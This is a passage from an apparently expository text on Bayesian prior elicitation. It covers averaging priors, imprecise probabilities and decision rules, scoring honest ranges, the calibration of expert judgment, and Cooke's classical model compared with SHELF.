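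A wide prior can also express a strong opinion. Suppose an expert gives only a median of 0.5 for a response rate. The widest beta priors with that median put almost half the probability near 0 and almost half near 1, which amounts to a strong belief that the drug works for nearly everyone or nearly no one.

Maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is an older rule of the same kind. Among all the distributions that match the answers, the analyst picks the one with the largest entropy:

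−∫ p(θ) log p(θ) dθ

For the response rate, this rule gives the flat prior, which seems sensible. It does much worse for the repair costs, where the quartiles are £1,000 and £2,700, the median is £1,700 and the maximum is £20,000. The rule spreads each quarter of the probability evenly over its interval, and the top interval runs from £2,700 to £20,000. The mean is then £3,850, and the probability of a repair above £10,000 is 14%, compared with at most 2.9% under the three fitted curves. Spreading the top quarter evenly over the logarithm of the cost would lower that probability to 9%, but the expert's answers give no reason to prefer either scale.

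A wide prior isn't neutral in hypothesis tests either. Suppose an estimate is two standard errors from zero. If the prior for the effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, the data favour an effect by about 2 to 1. If the prior's standard deviation is 100 standard errors, the data favour no effect by about 14 to 1.

### Averaging the priors

Bockting and colleagues average the priors from all their runs:

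p(θ) = Σ w_r p_r(θ)

w_r = exp(−γ Δ_r) / Σ exp(−γ Δ_v)

Here Δ_r is the excess loss of run r, meaning its loss minus the smallest loss in any run, and the sum in the denominator covers all the runs. A large γ puts nearly all the weight on the best-fitting prior, and γ = 0 gives equal weights. They used γ = 1 throughout. Here is an example with three runs:

| Run | Loss | Excess loss | Weight | Weight if all losses were ten times as large |
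|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

They write that a weight can be interpreted as the probability that the run represents the best prior. The last column shows why this interpretation is doubtful. Their loss for outcomes depends on the unit of measurement, so recording heights in millimetres instead of centimetres would multiply that loss by ten and change the weights, although the priors and the expert's answers stay the same. The scale of the loss also depends on the factors they set by hand for its parts, such as 0.1 for correlations.

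The interpretation comes from Akaike weights, which statisticians use to compare models. The exponent in an Akaike weight comes from a log-likelihood, which has a fixed scale. A mismatch with an expert's answers has such a scale only if the analyst also models the expert's errors, as Hartmann and colleagues did.

If the priors fitted equally well, their excess losses would be zero and their weights equal. Unequal weights therefore reflect unfinished searches, chance variation in the simulations, or real differences in fit. The weights were nearly equal in Bockting and colleagues' binomial study, but clearly unequal in their first study with three groups.

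Equal weights aren't neutral either, because priors get more weight when more runs end near them. If 25 of 30 searches end near τ = 6 and five end near τ = 8, priors near 6 get five times the weight of those near 8 just because of where the searches started. It is easier to defend Bockting and colleagues' other use for the weights, which is to spot unusual runs and discuss them with the expert.

Averaging the priors has an advantage over picking one, because it turns some of their disagreement into extra uncertainty. Suppose the analyst weights the priors with τ = 6, 8 and 9.8 equally, and a pupil scores 70. The posterior for the school's average then has a mean of 63.1 and a standard deviation of 6.4, whereas none of the three priors alone gives a standard deviation above 4.8. Marks from several pupils would also shift weight towards the priors that better predict how much those marks differ.

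But averaging the priors still gives one exact-looking number, and that number depends on the weights. Picard and Vander Wiel make this complaint about putting a further prior on the hyperparameters, which amounts to averaging over a continuous family.

### What an average preserves

If every prior in a family gives an event the same probability, any average of those priors does too. For example, each prior on the inspector's quarter circle gives a 5% probability to a mark above 66.45, and so does any average of them. Averaging therefore preserves the quantiles of outcomes on which the priors agree. It also preserves such quantiles of R² when the program calculates R² separately for each draw of the parameters.

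Correlations are not safe. Suppose two normal priors for β₀ and β₁ have the same centre and a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviations are 1 and 3 under one prior, and 3 and 1 under the other. Both priors give the sum β₀ + β₁ a variance of

1 + 9 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 13

Averaging the priors with equal weights leaves the variance of the sum unchanged. But each parameter then has a variance of 5 and the covariance between them is 1.5, so the correlation falls to 0.3, and an expert who insisted on 0.5 could reasonably reject the average.

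The same can happen to R² when it means the share of variance that comes from differences between schools. Suppose two priors both have τ = 6 and σ = 8, but one is centred on 45 and the other on 55. Both give an R² of 0.36 and a 62% probability of a mark between 40 and 60. Averaging the two priors leaves that probability at 62%, but the uncertainty about the centre adds 25 to the variance of the school's average mark, which raises R² to 0.49.

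Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, conclude that a set of priors shouldn't automatically include the averages of its members, because averaging can lose a judgment the members share. In their example, one expert gives event A a probability of 0.4 and event B a probability of 0.2, another gives 0.6 and 0.8, and both consider the events independent. Under the equal average, A has a probability of 0.5, but learning that B happened raises it to 0.56, so the events are no longer independent.

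### Reporting a range

Picard and Vander Wiel computed their final result under 16 priors from the corners of their family. The probability that the detonators were safe enough ranged from 0.30 to 0.65, compared with 0.45 under a single prior.

A range like this can be enough to make a decision. If a safety board wanted to be 95% sure that the detonators were safe, it would refuse approval under all 16 priors, and nobody would have to choose between them. If it only wanted them to be more likely safe than not, the decision would depend on which prior it used.

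The range reflects only the assumptions the analyst varied. Picard and Vander Wiel's main model was a probit model, which uses the normal curve to relate drop height to the probability of going off. When they replaced it with a Weibull model, the range became 0.01 to 0.07, which doesn't overlap with the first range. The two models fit the drops from 45 to 90 cm about equally well, but they extrapolate very differently to 5 cm. In this case the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prior, and a report that varied only the prior would have been misleading.

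### Choosing an option when the priors disagree

Suppose further questions have narrowed the inspector's τ to between 6 and 8, still on the quarter circle, and a pupil then scores 40. The posterior probability that the school's average is below 45 is 0.39 with τ = 6 and 0.61 with τ = 8. The education authority can pay for extra teachers, which help only if the average is below 45, or for a new library, which helps only if it isn't. It can also pay for half of each, which does some good either way:

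| Option | Value if the average is below 45 | Value otherwise | Expected value across the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra teachers | 10 | 0 | 3.9 to 6.1 |
| New library | 0 | 10 | 3.9 to 6.1 |
| Half of each | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With a single prior, the authority would choose the option with the highest expected value. Schervish and colleagues compare three ways to extend this to a set of priors, and here they all give different answers:

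- **Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin) looks at the worst expected value of each option across the family and chooses the option for which it is highest. The authority pays for half of each.
- **E-admissibility**, which Levi proposed, allows any option that is best under at least one prior. The authority may choose the teachers or the library, but not half of each, because under every prior one of the other two is worth at least 5.
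- **Maximality**, which goes back to Amartya Sen and Walley, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior. All three options survive, since the teachers are worse than half of each when τ = 6 and the library is worse when τ = 8.

Γ-maximin usually gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the most extreme priors in the family. If the probability had ranged from 0.46 to 0.54, the worst expected value of either the teachers or the library would have been 4.6, and the half-of-each option would not have been chosen. This dependence is uncomfortable when the family's exact boundary is arbitrary.

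E-admissibility seems more convincing when the family exists only because the questioning was incomplete. One of the priors is then the expert's own, and half of each isn't the best option under any of them. Levi suggested using the worst case to break ties among the E-admissible options, but here the teachers and the library have equally bad worst cases. The authority therefore has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easier to reverse.

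### When new data widen the range

Carrying a family through can also have the odd result that data make the answer less precise. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation as a range of probabilities that gets wider whatever the data turn out to be. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with coins. Suppose one coin is fair and the other lands heads with an unknown probability p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the two coins match is

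½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

for every p. Now the fair coin lands heads. The coins match only if the other one also lands heads, so the probability of a match is p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the fair coin had landed tails, the probability would have been 1 − p, with the same range.

The school model behaves similarly. Before the exam, every prior on the quarter circle gives a probability of 0.5 that the school's average is above 50. After any mark above 50, the probability ranges from 0.5 to 1, and after any mark below 50, it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

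The arithmetic is correct. Before the toss, the ignorance about the second coin cancelled out, so the exact figure of one half didn't reflect any knowledge of that coin. But dilation causes trouble for anyone who decides by the worst case. They would value a ticket that pays $1 if the coins match at 50 cents before the toss, and at nothing after seeing the fair coin, however it lands. They would therefore pay almost 50 cents not to look, while someone with a single prior never has a reason to pay to avoid free information.

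When a range widens, Picard and Vander Wiel advise finding out why. The data may have surprised the expert, or the family may combine the views of several experts, one of whom is badly calibrated.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* points out that an analyst with a range of probabilities also has to choose an updating rule. Some rules narrow the range whatever the data are, "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, show that a range can also narrow without new evidence. By their definition, an analyst who picks one prior or averages the family narrows the range in this way.

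### Rewarding an honest range

An expert whose belief is indeterminate should ideally have a reason to state the whole range of probabilities. When the belief is a single probability, the Brier score gives the expert a reason to state it truthfully. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects a smaller penalty from saying 0.7 than from any other answer. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

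Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011) that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for ranges. The obvious attempts fail in opposite directions. If the penalty is the squared error of the upper bound when the event happens and of the lower bound when it doesn't, the range from 0 to 1 always gets a penalty of zero. If the width is added to the penalty, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while a single probability of 0.5 gets only 1/4.

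A graph shows why no cleverer formula will work. Every forecast has one loss if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If we plot one loss against the other, the points for single probabilities form a continuous curve. If the point for a range lies above the curve, some single probability has a smaller loss whether or not the event happens. If it lies on the curve, the range has exactly the same losses as a single probability, so the expert has no reason to prefer it. If it lies below the curve, some people who sincerely believe in a single probability would do better to state the range.

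Seidenfeld and colleagues found a solution that scores the two bounds separately and uses one score only to break ties in the other. It works for experts who decide by the worst case. It fails if the two scores are added together, because an expert who knows nothing then loses 2 by honestly saying "0 to 1" and only 1.5 by saying 0.5. An ordinary payment is a single number, so it is hard to see how a client could use this method to pay an expert.

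Under the Brier score, an expert who decides by the worst case will report 0.5 whenever their range of probabilities includes it. Schervish and colleagues show that this safe answer becomes 0.58 under another strictly proper score, so the forecast may depend more on the score than on the expert's beliefs. An expert who uses E-admissibility would accept exactly the forecasts in their set of probabilities, so the analyst could ask for all of them. But only the forecast the expert submits is scored, so the score gives them no incentive to list every acceptable one.

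Track records don't solve the problem either, because someone can stay calibrated by always saying "0 to 1". *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a set of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. For example, ten forecasts of 0.3 to 0.7 are calibrated if three to seven of the events happen.

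Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the impossibility result against philosophers who want beliefs to be ranges and also want to judge them by their accuracy. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar result. If honesty must be at least as good as any other report under every probability in the expert's range, the score has to be the same for all reports. They get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast:

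1. The decision maker tells the expert how they will randomly choose the weights for the two ends of the range.
2. The expert reports a range.
3. The decision maker draws the weights, uses them to turn the range into a single probability, and acts on it.
4. The expert gets a share of the benefit.

If the decision maker always used the midpoint, an expert who believed the probability was between 0.3 and 0.7 would score just as well by reporting 0.5. If the decision maker instead weights the two endpoints at random, a false report leads to the wrong probability for some draws. When the decision maker's losses follow the Brier score and every weighting is equally likely, reporting 0.5 gives the expert an average loss 0.013 higher than reporting the honest range.

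That incentive is weak, and it depends on the strong assumption that the expert evaluates their own prospects with the weights the decision maker draws. An expert who considers the worst case instead may still gain by misreporting. The method also treats a set of probabilities as equivalent to the same set with all its averages added, an equivalence that Schervish and colleagues reject in their example about independence.

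An analyst can avoid the problem when the family exists only because the questioning was incomplete. The expert then states single numbers, such as the probability of a mark above 60, and the analyst can reward honest answers with an ordinary strictly proper score.

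## How well calibrated are experts, and should their track record count?

An expert's answers can determine a prior completely and still be wrong. Suppose an expert puts the quartiles of a response rate at 0.28 and 0.42, but only a third of her 50% ranges contain the true value. Every prior in the family has those quartiles, so all of them are probably too narrow. The checks described so far can't reveal this, because they compare her answers with each other or with her own beliefs. Testing her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, requires asking her questions whose answers are known or soon will be.

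### How often the truth is a surprise

The best-known experiments date from 1969. Alpert and Raiffa, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, described how students at Harvard Business School, all familiar with the basics of decision analysis, gave five quantiles for each of a list of quantities. Different groups gave different extreme values. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, report how often the truth fell outside them:

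| Extreme values requested | Truth outside | Should be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 40% | 0.2% |
| Lowest and highest possible values | 47% | 0% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | 38% | Very low |

The 98% intervals contained the true value only 54% of the time. The wording made little difference, as in O'Hagan's taxi exercise. In two further groups, the interquartile ranges were also too narrow, containing 33% of the true values instead of 50%.

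People were still overconfident when they were given data. In a 1973 study by Brown, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, with the historical figures in front of them. The truth fell outside their 98% intervals 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, an interval from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the truth.

Telling people to check their work did not help either. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy urged graduate students to make sure that their quartiles captured half the probability. Most of those who then changed their answers made the range narrower, and only 25% of the true values fell between the quartiles.

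### Experts in their own fields

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. In two studies by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters gave quantiles for the next day's high temperature, and 45% and 54% of the true values fell between the quartiles. But Staël von Holstein's forecasters, who predicted temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, did about as badly as the students. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that 27% of the true values fell between the forecasters' quartiles and 30% fell outside their 98% intervals. Forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature every day and soon learn whether they were right, which probably matters more than their expertise.

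Feedback doesn't always help, though. One expert predicted attendance for 175 films at two local cinemas over more than a year, and learned the result each time. Only 37% of the results fell between the predicted quartiles, and the expert improved only in the first few days.

The most relevant evidence comes from 33 professional elicitations from 2006 to 2015, which Colson and Cooke reviewed in *Expert Elicitation* (2018). Experts in these studies answered test questions from their own fields. Fewer than a third of them passed a test of statistical accuracy that nearly all perfectly calibrated experts should pass.

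Ranges that are too narrow are especially dangerous when an analysis combines many of them, because the errors compound instead of cancelling out. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention a $3 million report on nuclear safety that described failure rates by their 5% and 95% quantiles at each level of the analysis.

### How much of this is the experimenters' doing?

In *The 'heuristics and biases' bias in expert elicitation*, Kynn (2008) argues that statisticians treated the psychology of the early 1970s as settled on how badly people judge probabilities. According to Kynn, later research refuted many of those claims, and elicitation researchers almost completely ignored more than a decade of work on framing and on the benefits of asking about frequencies. We may therefore learn little from students answering trivia questions about how well a trained doctor judges probabilities in a well-run session.

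The choice of questions is one reason to doubt the early experiments. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* points out that researchers who pick "almanac" questions, such as the populations of cities, may unconsciously choose ones with surprising answers, so that even a sensible person would miss more often than their stated probabilities imply. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's questions avoid this problem because they concerned the students' own answers to a survey, such as what share preferred bourbon to Scotch. On these, 58% of the true values fell between the quartiles, but 17% still fell outside the extreme quantiles. Selvidge, who used similar questions in 1975, found 56% and 10%. The choice of questions, or perhaps their difficulty, may therefore explain much of the trouble with quartiles, but it doesn't explain the trouble with 98% intervals.

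Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, also raise a logical objection. They prove that, without feedback, a coherent person expects to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, a doctor might believe that a drug works either in all ten hospitals testing it or in none, and that the probability that it works is 0.7. She should give each hospital a probability of 0.7, but she knows that either 100% or 0% of the trials will succeed. Her record will look badly calibrated even though she hasn't made a mistake. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspect that people really are widely overconfident, but they doubt that training people to be calibrated is worthwhile.

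These objections are weaker against Colson and Cooke's figure, because the experts were taking part in real studies and answering questions from their own fields. But studies of this kind usually ask for 5% and 95% quantiles, which people judge badly. A panel that gives quartiles after a morning of practice could be much better calibrated, but there is little evidence either way.

### Better questions, training and corrections

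How the questions are asked makes a large difference. In Selvidge's study, people who gave the quartiles before the extreme quantiles had surprises 8% of the time, compared with 16% for the opposite order. The SHELF procedure nonetheless starts with the lowest and highest plausible values, so that the expert thinks about the whole range. However, it uses those values mainly to prepare the expert and fits the curve to the quartiles.

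An analyst can also ask for two values that split the range into three equally likely parts. When 70 students at the US Defense Intelligence School did this, 29% of the true values fell in the middle part, close to the 33% expected with perfect calibration. They did much worse when they named the most likely value and then two values half as likely. Only 39% of the true values fell between those two, instead of about 75%. Calibration also varied by subject. In experiments by Pitz, the middle third held 23% of the true values for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of famous buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people.

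Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards got the largest improvement by naming values and asking for probabilities. The truth fell outside the resulting 98% intervals 5% of the time, compared with 34% when people gave quantiles. This seems to contradict the earlier advice to avoid naming values because people anchor on them, but anchoring may explain the improvement. People who adjust too little from a best guess give quantiles that are too close together, whereas people who adjust too little from a probability of 0.5 give probabilities that are too moderate, which widens the distribution. If so, one bias is offsetting another, and the analyst can't assume they are the same size. Pitz's results don't fit this explanation, because they show people being overconfident even about a single named value.

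Training improves calibration somewhat. After Alpert and Raiffa showed two groups their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values, the share of true values outside the 98% intervals ("surprises") fell from 39% to 23%, and the share between the quartiles rose from 33% to 44%. In another study, four sessions with extensive feedback cut surprises from 39% to 12%. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that about a third of their subjects seemed to need no training on some tasks, and that the benefits of training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Practice questions should therefore resemble the real ones, but many trials don't use any. Only 22 of the 41 publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed reported preparing the experts at all.

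The analyst could widen the expert's ranges instead of retraining the expert. Andrew Gelman suggests a simple rule in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The expert gives a reasonable range without worrying about its probability, and the analyst assumes that it has only a 33% chance of containing the truth, as in Alpert and Raiffa's experiments. For a normal distribution, a 33% range extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 50% range extends 0.67, so multiplying the width by about 1.5 gives a 50% range. Tripling that width gives a 95% range. For quantities that can't be negative, the analyst widens the range on the logarithmic scale.

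For the repair costs, this correction widens the quartiles from £1,000 and £2,700 to about £780 and £3,460. The mean of a lognormal prior rises from £2,190 to about £3,020, and the probability of a repair costing more than £10,000 rises from 0.8% to 5%. The correction raises the mean by more than switching from the gamma curve to the inverse gamma did, so the calibration of the quartiles deserves at least as much attention as the choice of curve.

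The rule sensibly builds the 95% range from the middle range, because stated extremes need a different correction. If errors are normal, the quartile ranges in Alpert and Raiffa's two untrained groups needed widening by a factor of 1.6, and the 98% ranges by a factor of 2.7.

Any such correction assumes that the expert is as overconfident as the people in the experiments. An analyst with records of the expert's past estimates can do better, and Falconer and colleagues describe a method for learning the expert's biases from those records. But Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that the old questions must be as difficult as the new ones, and that an expert who suspects a correction may start to compensate for it. Corrected probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose an expert gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but according to her records,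 events she rates at 0.8 happen 70% of the time and those she rates at 0.1 happen 10% of the time. The corrected probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, uses each expert's calibration to decide how much weight the expert gets in a panel. As Colson and Cooke note, experts are needed where data are missing, so the analyst usually can't check their answers to the questions of interest. The experts therefore also answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't.

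Suppose two experts each give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for ten seed questions. The quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the truth with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

For Expert A, the ten true values fall into these ranges 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. For Expert B, the counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half the truths lie outside the 90% intervals. With s for the observed shares, the mismatch is

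I = Σ s_j ln(s_j / p_j)

where an empty range contributes zero. For Expert A this is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075

If the expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, 2 × 10 × I has approximately a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains the accuracy score as the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The score is 0.68 for Expert A and 0.014 for Expert B.

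Accuracy alone would reward an expert who gives very wide ranges of the right probability, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst picks a background range that covers all the experts' answers and a little more. If r_j is the share of the background range that lies in the expert's range j, the information is

Σ p_j ln(p_j / r_j)

averaged over the questions. Suppose the background range always runs from 0 to 100, Expert A's quantiles are always 20, 50 and 80, and Expert B's are 45, 50 and 55. The weights are proportional to accuracy times information:

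| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Truths in the four ranges | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| 2 × 10 × I | 1.50 | 10.62 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Weight | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Expert B is nearly eight times as informative but gets only 14% of the weight, because accuracy scores vary far more than information scores. The analyst can also give no weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, Expert A would get all the weight.

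The accuracy score is a p-value, so it also depends on the number of questions. If both experts answered 20 questions with the same proportions in each range as before, Expert A's score would fall from 0.68 to 0.39 and Expert B's from 0.014 to 0.0001. Scores from studies with different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable without adjustment.

A score based on ten questions also depends heavily on luck. An expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 scores 0.83, while one with 0, 5, 5 and 0 scores 0.55, and both results are common for a calibrated expert. An overconfident expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of capturing it in at least nine of ten. According to Bolger and Rowe (2015), it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Still, the differences between experts in Cooke's panels are larger than chance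 alone would produce. Ten questions can identify someone like Expert B, but they can't reliably rank two fairly good experts.

Good seed questions are also hard to write. Morgan and colleagues note that seed questions must be close enough to the trial to test the relevant expertise, but not so close that they overlap with the questions of interest. For a rare disease, there may be few known facts to ask about.

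### Weighting, averaging or talking it over

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which was the most common form of pooling in the trials Morgan and colleagues reviewed. SHELF relies on discussion instead. The experts first write down their medians and quartiles in private. A facilitator then reveals the answers, and the experts explain their differences and agree on what a "rational impartial observer" who had heard them would believe. The probabilistic Delphi method is one compromise, in which experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous summaries and the analyst pools the results.

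O'Hagan's main objection to pooling is that a weighted average of several people's distributions doesn't represent what anyone believes. The rational impartial observer is fictional too, but experts can at least judge whether a distribution would be reasonable for such a person. They can also correct misunderstandings and share evidence, which a pooling formula can't do for them.

In a group discussion, a strong personality can dominate, junior experts can defer to senior ones, and the wish for agreement can make the group overconfident. Even an experienced facilitator may find it hard to tell whether this has happened. In O'Hagan's 2014 workshop on long-term conditions, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had given less than 0.25 on their own. The experts had reasons, but the written record omits them, and O'Hagan concedes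 that a reader will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions. This comparison favoured performance weights because the same questions had been used to set them. Robert Clemen had already made this criticism in 2008, and found that on questions left out of the weighting, Cooke's method gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights.

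Colson and Cooke therefore split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. With 80% of the questions used to set the weights, the combined distribution had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of equal weighting but was about twice as informative. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of the two measures in 26 of the 33 studies. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, which concerns the risk of an invasive fish in Lake Erie, also found that performance weights did somewhat worse on new questions but still did better than equal weights.

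Whether performance weights are better than equal weights depends on how much accuracy one will give up for narrower distributions. They have three quarters of the accuracy and twice the information, so they score 1.5 times as high if the product of the two is the right measure. Someone who mainly fears an overconfident prior could still choose equal weights. Small trials have the least data with which to correct a prior that is narrow and wrong, so Morgan and colleagues make a weak argument when they suggest that rare-disease trials may need the more informative prior because they have so few patients.

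Weighting experts by performance, as Cooke's method does, may be only slightly more accurate than weighting them equally. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an analysis of 48 datasets in which the error was only 3% higher with equal weights than with Cooke's. It also cites a 2009 study by Lin and Cheng in which the two methods performed similarly and both beat the best single expert.

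### One panel, three methods

Williams and colleagues were also the first to compare Cooke's method directly with SHELF. They were planning a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, and three specialists who had worked on the test answered ten seed questions about how often the disease occurs and how doctors diagnose it. Each specialist answered alone, and the three then discussed the same questions in a SHELF meeting. For Cooke's method, the weights for each question came from the other nine. Here are the scores:

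| Score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Cooke's method | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 14.7 | 18.8 |
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.9 |
| Quadratic (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which depend on the whole distribution. Cooke's method gave the most accurate medians. Combining the experts helped under every method, except that Expert 3 alone had a slightly lower squared error than the equal-weights combination.

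Three experts are too few to settle the dispute, and the design favoured SHELF. By the time of the meeting, the experts had already thought about every question once, and they now had a facilitator who could explain anything unclear. A fairer test would also let each expert answer a second time alone. Leaving out one question at a time may also put Cooke's method at a disadvantage. If an expert did badly on only one question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the combined answer to that question.

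The weights also depended heavily on which questions were included. With all ten, Expert 1 got no weight, and Experts 2 and 3 got 0.52 and 0.48. Expert 1's answers had been very different from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four, the weights for Experts 1, 2 and 3 would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29. Expert 1's views moved closer to the others' in the meeting, so the problem may have been the scale rather than ignorance of the disease. A short conversation can correct that kind of misreading, which a weighting formula handles by excluding the expert.

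None of the methods protects against an error that all the experts share. On two questions, all three specialists guessed too high, and so did the group. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kevin Wilson, which found that experts' errors had correlations of 0.67 or more in 93% of the elicitation studies it tested. With a correlation of 0.67, averaging any number of equally good experts can't reduce the error variance below 67% of a single expert's.

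O'Hagan says that nobody can yet say which protocol is best, because finding out would take an experiment that randomly assigned many real experts to different protocols and asked them many questions whose answers later became known. Until someone runs one, it seems reasonable to use a track record to identify seriously overconfident experts and widen their ranges, but not to give much importance to a difference between weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If the experts can meet, they should discuss their differences before anyone computes a weight.

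### Why a track record can't choose within a family

Cooke's accuracy score depends only on which of the ranges set by the expert's quantiles each true value falls into. Two priors with the same 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles therefore get the same accuracy score, however much they differ elsewhere. They also get the same information score, because the only features of the prior in its formula are those quantiles. A long and excellent track record can show that an expert's quantiles deserve trust, but it gives no reason to prefer one prior with those quantiles over another.

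A record based on quartiles, for example, can hardly distinguish the three curves for the repair costs. The logarithmic score can distinguish them because it uses the height of the density at the true value. But the experts in the motor neurone study gave only a few numbers for each question, and Williams and colleagues fitted a normal or lognormal curve to the quartiles before calculating this score. The score therefore partly measures how well the analyst chose the curve.

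With enough seed questions, an analyst could check which kind of curve suits an expert's errors. The truth should exceed the fitted gamma's 99% quantile in 1% of cases if the gamma is right, and in 5% to 10% if the inverse gamma is right. With ten questions, the analyst should expect fewer than one such case under the gamma and at most one under the inverse gamma, so the check would need something like a hundred.

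The problem is worse for the school inspector, because a record of predicting single marks can't show how much of the variation is between schools. Suppose she has predicted the mark of one pupil at each of 200 schools, and her quantiles were all perfectly calibrated. Her record fits τ = 6 and σ = 8 as well as τ = 9.8 and σ = 2, because both pairs imply the same distribution for a single mark. Marks from two pupils at each school would distinguish the pairs, but the analyst could then estimate the variation between schools directly from those marks and would hardly need the inspector.

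### When experts disagree with each other

So far, the family of plausible priors has described one expert, but priors also vary between experts. Kass and Greenhouse coined the phrase "community of priors" in 1989 for the range of beliefs that equally qualified experts can hold about the same effect (Gill and Walker, 2005, *Elicited Priors for Bayesian Model Specifications in Political Science Research*). A trial analyst might use a sceptical prior centred on no effect and an enthusiastic prior from the treatment's supporters, then check whether the data would convince both sides.

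The spread within one expert's family of priors and the spread between experts need different treatment. Further questions can narrow one expert's family if the earlier questions were incomplete, but they won't make two experts agree. Shared evidence and discussion might, and any disagreement that remains is itself a finding. Kuhnert and colleagues, in *Expert Opinion in Statistical Models*, advise analysts to keep variability and ignorance separate when they pool experts. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that combining opinions can hide disagreement and that the combined distribution need not represent a consensus.

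The earlier example of two experts, with normal priors centred on 40 and 60 and a standard deviation of 5 each, shows how an average mixes the two. The variance of the equally weighted average is

25 + 100 = 125

where 25 is each expert's own uncertainty and 100 comes from the distance between them. A reader who sees only the standard deviation of 11 can't tell that both experts are fairly confident and that at least one of them is badly wrong.

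Some methods lose the disagreement between experts. In an example from Gill and Walker, eight election experts state the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of campaign contributions to candidates for the US Senate. Their medians range from $0.9 million to $2.5 million. Fitting one straight line through all 24 answers gives a normal prior with a median of $1.46 million and a standard deviation of $0.8 million. The slope of the line reflects how far apart each expert's own quantiles are, while the differences between experts become scatter around the line, which isn't used in the prior. Fitting a separate normal curve to each expert's median and outer quantiles, then averaging the eight curves with equal weights, gives a standard deviation of about $1.1 million. Disagreement accounts for about a quarter of that variance. The rest of the gap between the two standard deviations arises because Gill and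 Walker's calculation wrongly assumes that normal quantiles lie on a straight line when plotted against probability.

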